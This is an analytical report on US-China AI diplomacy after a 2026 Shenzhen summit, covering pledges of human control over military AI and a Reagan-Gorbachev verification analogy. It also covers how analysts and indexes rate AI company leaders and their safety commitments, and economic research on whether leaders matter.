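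In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. Bessent announced the military understanding on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding wasn't in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's own descriptions leave its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version might rule out defences that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react, while the second might let a commander approve a whole campaign and let a machine choose every target.

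Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in November 2024, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that pledge in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons but is less well established. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

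China does sometimes agree to written texts on military AI. A week after Shenzhen, it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. That statement sets no limits either, but other governments can at least read what the two countries agreed.

None of this would slow development. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters in November that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A serious limit on training might well destroy that much value.

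### Has the dialogue met?

American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI just before the September summit, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, counted this as the first round, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and said the next would be on 27 November.

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet. The spokeswoman gave no date and told him to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent and He Lifeng don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

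Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on 27 November, and in early December The Free Press Journal still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The two governments may have met privately, but if they didn't, they missed the only AI deadline set at the three summits.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) suggested that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more useful than another general statement on human control, but pre-release requirements, like Hassabis's proposed tests, would miss models that developers use internally.

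### "As long as you and I are in charge"

In his opening remarks in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi had met him at the airport the day before, which he hadn't done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

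On 16 November, three days before the summit, Trump's Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Within a week of the summit, news organisations reported that Washington planned new tariffs on China and other countries (Africanews, *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*, 2026).

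The personal relationship between Xi and Trump probably helped to contain the dispute. Xi didn't cancel the meeting, and the Chinese account left out the chip curbs. But the relationship didn't stop Trump's administration from imposing the curbs or lead Trump to withdraw them.

Xi may be courting Trump for protection from Trump's own officials rather than out of trust. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" in a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried. According to the report, officials in Beijing blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. If so, Xi has a reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump, but no particular reason to slow down Chinese AI.

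Chinese officials have a similar complaint about the Americans. A China Daily editorial on 12 November said it was contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Bessent disagrees. He thinks the United States can stay ahead and still agree that machines shouldn't start wars. He has a point about war, but it is harder to ask a rival to limit its pace while trying to keep it behind.

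### What would survive a change of leader

Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi is 73 and has no public successor. Earlier talks suggest that little of the two leaders' dialogue might outlast them. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warned against repeating. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China regarded the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks. The two governments didn't hold a second round before Biden left office. Fudan University described the agenda as having "restarted" only in May 2026.

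Trade negotiators now handle most of the AI talks between China and the United States. They meet often, which should keep AI on the agenda, but any trade dispute could disrupt the talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials responsible for the AI talks will be busy with tariffs.

Military contacts have lasted longer. Under a 1998 agreement, the two armed forces meet to discuss accidents at sea and in the air. They met again in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China suspended these meetings in August 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan and resumed them only in 2024. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI hotline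 could fail the same way unless both governments agree beforehand to answer it during a dispute.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable once they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The AI channel has no known staff or written procedures yet, so a new president would inherit very little.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the inspectors

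Personal trust between leaders can still make an agreement possible. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and again in Reykjavik in October 1986. At the second meeting they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Reagan wouldn't confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory. But each had learned how far the other was prepared to go. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on medium-range missiles also settle the argument about missile defence. That December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

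Gorbachev had other reasons to sign. The Soviet economy was struggling, and NATO had deployed its own missiles in Europe in 1983. But the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles while the United States gave up 846. A leader who expected Reagan to attack would hardly have accepted those terms.

Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the treaty gave both sides ways to verify. For 13 years inspectors could visit missile sites at short notice, see missiles destroyed, and keep a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. American officials had wanted even broader inspections, but they trimmed their demands once Moscow began to accept them, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American sites. AI companies that want evaluators to inspect their rivals would likewise have to accept inspections themselves.

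The treaty outlasted both leaders' time in office and the Soviet Union. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American officials said Russia had first flown in the late 2000s. Russia denied the accusation. Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and one of his complaints was that it didn't bind China.

Russia could have tested a missile away from the inspected sites even if inspections had continued, so their end may not have caused the breach. But without inspectors, the two governments were left arguing over secret intelligence.

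Trump and Xi are roughly where Reagan and Gorbachev were after their 1985 Geneva summit, with some goodwill and a general statement. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them, but an engineer can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives. Large data centres are harder to hide, so an agreement would probably have to start with the chips inside them. Neither government has publicly proposed that for the new dialogue.

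### Applying the four tests to Xi

Xi's call for human control is so vague that a censored chatbot, a missile that needs a general's approval and a laboratory that has paused its training could all satisfy it. The incident channel is more specific about what governments should do, but not about when they should do it.

China has slowed its AI development somewhat by buying few American chips, which suggests that Xi will accept slower progress for something he values. So far that has been independence from the United States. Beijing is not known to have made a leading laboratory delay a model because it was too capable to control.

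The third test, whether a promise holds when a rival pulls ahead, is hard to apply to a country that is already behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a company willing to pace itself races until it has caught up. American leaders therefore can't learn from China's present speed whether Xi intends to slow down later. They could ask him to say publicly what China would do if it caught up.

Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies publish and estimate how many chips the companies have, but they have no comparable way to examine unreleased models. Chinese courts are also unlikely to hold the party's leader to a promise. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least write down what they agreed in Shenzhen and define which AI incidents each government must report.

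## How analysts rate the leaders, and what comparative evidence shows

Outsiders know much more about the heads of American AI companies than about Xi, but they still disagree about whom to trust. This is partly because some analysts judge whether a leader means what he says, while others judge whether he could act on it.

### Verdicts on individual leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the harshest judges. They say the heads of the top AI companies don't seem honest or rule-abiding enough for governments to make deals with. They hesitantly prefer Hassabis to the others, but they have heard of people who feared him enough to start rival companies, and they acknowledge that those people may know something they don't. They gave this advice in 2025, when Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind.

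Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument, besides the one about honesty, against giving company heads any influence. They think that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if he succeeded, another developer would take OpenAI's place. The pauses of 2026 show that he can at least stop work for a week or two. Nobody knows how long a pause his staff and investors would accept.

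Zvi Mowshowitz judges the companies on each promise separately, as he did with their pledges to admit outside evaluators. His main complaint about Anthropic is that its standards are too low, and he considers even the practices it hopes rivals will copy "woefully inadequate". He says the company has no plan at all, in reply to some critics who accuse it of planning to hand power to AI systems.

Some writers think Altman, Musk or Trump is steadier than his reputation, though not necessarily cautious. Paul Graham co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it in 2014. In May 2024 he denied a widespread story that the firm had later fired Altman. Graham said he and his partners had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, but would have been happy for him to stay. If that is right, critics should stop citing the episode as part of a pattern.

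Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a man whose moods change suddenly but whose aims have lasted since he was a student, when he decided that the internet, sustainable energy and space travel would matter most to humanity. Thomas Wright, a foreign policy scholar, argued in *Politico* in January 2016 that Trump's view of the world was coherent and dated from the 1980s, when he began complaining about allies and trade. Wright meant this as a warning, but other governments can plan around a president whose aims they dislike if those aims stay the same.

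But leaders with stable goals can still act inconsistently. Musk signed a call for a pause within two weeks of registering xAI, and Trump banned and then allowed the same Nvidia chip within about three months. Both could say their long-term goals never changed, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what they will do this year.

### Can anybody say no?

In October, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argued in *Who Can Say No?* that the leaders' character matters little: "This is not a story about the people." They took the leaders at their word about wanting a slower race. But each company can slow its own work and not its rivals', they argued, and investors have bet on speed, so companies acting in good faith all go faster than any of them thinks wise.

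They define control as the power to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and undo the damage, held by someone who will suffer for failing to use it. At present the companies build the systems and make the decisions. Outside evaluators can examine the systems and warn about them but can't stop anything, and a government's power ends at its borders.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to say publicly who can stop a model. They would accept only an answer that names a person and gives a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and an example of a stop someone has used or tested. They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. The number they value most is how many decisions changed after someone objected.

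Amodei's postponement of pretraining partly meets this standard, because he announced it himself and said how long it would last. But the postponement was his own choice, so it doesn't show that anyone else at Anthropic could stop him. Other companies have the same weakness. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release independently of the executives.

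A pause by one company alone could make the world safer, contrary to the argument's claim. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. A leader's decision to restrain their own company can therefore matter even if nobody can stop the race as a whole.

Experts on AI risk seem to regard the race as dangerous but not beyond anyone's control. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition among developers and states tied for the highest severity, and on average the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. If companies and governments took pragmatic precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%, but competition wasn't one of them. They also held developers and governments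 most responsible for addressing AI risks in general.

The analysts' disagreements are easier to follow if each reason for trusting a leader is considered separately.

| Reason for trusting a leader | A judgement that depends on it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity: he believes his own warnings | Albergotti thinks Amodei does | What he says in private, and what he does when nothing has just gone wrong |
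| Consistency: his past conduct predicts his later conduct | Yudkowsky and Soares say Hassabis has kept his word | Many promises, followed over several years |
| Competence: his precautions would work | Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's would | Safety results that an outsider has checked |
| Willingness to bear costs | Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is willing sometimes | Losses that somebody else has measured |
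| Freedom to act | Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that Altman has much | A long pause that staff and investors accept |

Hassabis does well on consistency, but he lost much of his freedom to act when he stopped running his laboratory day to day. Musk has the most freedom of the leaders but has been among the least consistent. A rival deciding whether to slow down should care most about consistency and freedom to act, because an insincere leader who always keeps his word is a safer partner than a sincere one who can't. Sincerity matters more when nobody can check what a leader is doing.

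### Scoring the companies' promises

Researchers have also applied one checklist to every company rather than relying on personal impressions. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded fifteen companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety testing, security and openness, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, just ahead of Anthropic and Google, and Apple came last with 13%.

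The differences between the top scores mean very little. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI beat Anthropic by one question. The two people who scored each answer initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about seven per company.

Companies could also score well without doing much. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they didn't make any. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any evidence of a good practice, even if the company also did something that contradicted it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but some may have kept their security measures secret.

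OpenAI ranked first partly because of documents from 2024, the year it dissolved its superalignment team after reportedly withholding computing power it had promised the team. The eight White House commitments didn't cover that promise, and none involved slowing down.

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are a better test, because they did include a promise to stop. The signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The easiest promise to check was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month, the Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen original signatories had fallen short in some way. Four more companies signed later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety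 Policies* counts twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, and it wasn't clear who had the final say.

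Stelling and colleagues warned that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. A company may also abandon its commitment. Two months after they published their scores in December 2025, Anthropic, their highest scorer, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder still. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published a check on the Seoul promises, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*. It listed both xAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as "substantially implemented", but both ratings relied on the companies' own survey answers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this problem, in which laboratories define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

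The institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest comparison. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered by 3 June on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades, on the American university scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

| Company | White House commitments, scored to the end of 2024 | Seoul framework, November 2025 | Safety index, Summer 2026 |
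|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Substantially implemented, by its own account | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | Implementation in progress | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Extent of implementation unclear | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | Extent of implementation unclear | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Didn't sign | Substantially implemented, by its own account | F (0.65) |

xAI didn't return the institute's survey in 2026. The reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to its decisions about releases, so they considered the thresholds effectively non-binding. The company's practices may have changed a little in seven months, but the two results are so far apart that its earlier answers deserve little weight.

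No company did better than a D+ in existential safety, the area covering plans to control extreme risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, so Anthropic's lead comes mostly from other areas. Anthropic's highest grade was a B+ for information sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's safety framework still got the highest grade, a B-, because it was the most detailed.

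Raters find it much easier to score disclosure than restraint. Reviewers can read the safety report that a company usually publishes when it releases a model, but they may have nothing to read about a decision not to train one unless the company chooses to write about it. A ranking by the delays that companies claimed in 2026 would put Meta first because of Zuckerberg's undated claim about Muse. The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

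The Future of Life Institute publishes the index partly to pressure companies through their reputations. Between the winter and summer editions, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. The summer index came too early to cover the Hugging Face attack or the pauses that followed, and the institute's website listed no newer edition in early December.

External audits may soon provide better evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company had postponed a training run, although the auditors' role under the September accord is only to assess safety controls.

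### Do individual leaders change outcomes?

Even an accurate rating of a leader is little use if anyone else in the same job would behave the same way. Economists have tried to find out how much a leader's behavior depends on the person rather than the job.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who had worked at more than one large American company. Suppose a manager borrows heavily at one company and then moves to another that has always avoided debt. If the second company starts borrowing heavily too, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar used a regression to separate each manager's influence from the company's usual behaviour, and found that individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in how companies invested, borrowed and organised themselves. Older managers were more conservative on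 average, while those with business degrees were more aggressive.

Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, used the same approach and found that managers also influence how strongly a company's shares move with the market. Shareholders accept that kind of risk in return for profit, but most victims of an AI disaster would never have agreed to the risk.

The weakness of this method is that managers don't move at random. A board that wants to borrow more may hire somebody known for borrowing, so the change comes from the board. To avoid this problem, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons such as death, illness or ordinary retirement in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). They found that company policies changed no more than usual afterwards. This weakens the claim that a chief executive imposes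 a personal style, but a board that wanted caution could still get it by hiring a cautious person.

The theory in *Managerial Style and Attention* offers one reason why leaders might matter more at AI companies than elsewhere. In this theory, managers have limited attention, and in a complex business they spend it in ways that magnify small differences in their expertise. Two leaders who start out only slightly different may then run their companies very differently. This could apply to AI companies because deciding when a model is safe enough is complex.

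Bertrand and Schoar's method is hard to apply directly to the AI race because Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg all co-founded the companies they run. OpenAI has had no other long-serving chief executive since it became a large business, and Altman has never run another AI laboratory. Google DeepMind changed its head in August 2026, when Hassabis left, but one case proves little. Google was also recovering from a failed model at the time, so its faster releases that autumn may have had nothing to do with his departure.

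*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, tested whether heads of government affect economic growth. Countries often replace their leaders because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an election or a coup would confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed more after these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders do affect it. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced few constraints, and they found little sign of it in democracies.

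This suggests that Xi's disposition matters a good deal. By analogy, Musk's and Zuckerberg's should matter more than Pichai's, because shareholders can't remove Musk or Zuckerberg. Trump leads a democracy, but he and his officials have made much of their AI policy through letters and executive orders, so he is less constrained than a president who needs new laws.

In a second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with those that narrowly failed. Countries whose autocrats died were more likely to move towards democracy. The effects on war were less clear, though some evidence suggested that an assassination could prolong a small conflict but help to end a large one.

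All this research measures what happens to the leader's own company or country. The danger from the AI race depends on several companies and governments, and rivals may undo part of what a cautious leader achieves. The studies also identify a leader's influence only afterwards, so they give no reason to think analysts in December 2026 can tell which leaders will turn out well.

### How hindsight, ties and money bias ratings

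In 1975 the psychologist Barry Staw asked groups of students to forecast a company's results. He then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, choosing at random rather than by their actual performance. Students told they had done well described their teams as more cohesive and more open to new ideas than those told they had done badly.

People who judge AI leaders can easily be swayed by how a decision turned out. Amodei's extra week of tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks conscientious because the team decided that the model was less dangerous than it had feared. It would look inadequate if somebody had later used the model to make a weapon. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest reducing this bias by having companies record the evidence and any objections before each major decision, so that a later review could judge the decision by what people knew when they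 made it.

Raters who know a leader personally have seen things that others haven't, but they also have friendships and grudges. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, in 2010, so he has known Hassabis for a long time. Yudkowsky may be right that Hassabis keeps his word, or Hassabis may have had little reason to break his word to Yudkowsky. Graham defended Altman, whom he had chosen to run Y Combinator, and Graham's wife, Jessica Livingston, was one of OpenAI's original donors.

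The Future of Life Institute also has ties to companies it rates. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic came top of the institute's index. Another tie could have counted against OpenAI, because Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded Encode, the campaign group that OpenAI subpoenaed in its dispute with Musk. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these ties affected the ratings.

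A rater's beliefs can also influence which questions it asks. The institute organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one indicator in its index records whether companies endorsed that statement. Mistral, which came last, said the index didn't suit companies whose models anybody can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, which covers whether companies stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training.

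Money can bias opinions in either direction. Musk spoke much more favorably of Anthropic once it was renting his computers. Employees who own shares may be slow to see faults in their chief executive, while a former employee who now works at a competing laboratory gains if customers lose confidence in that executive. The reviewers also noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outside groups that test their models.

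A rating is more convincing when it goes against the rater's interests or sympathies. Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but its reviewers still gave his company, xAI, a failing grade. Yudkowsky and Soares's favorable remarks about Hassabis are more convincing for the same reason.
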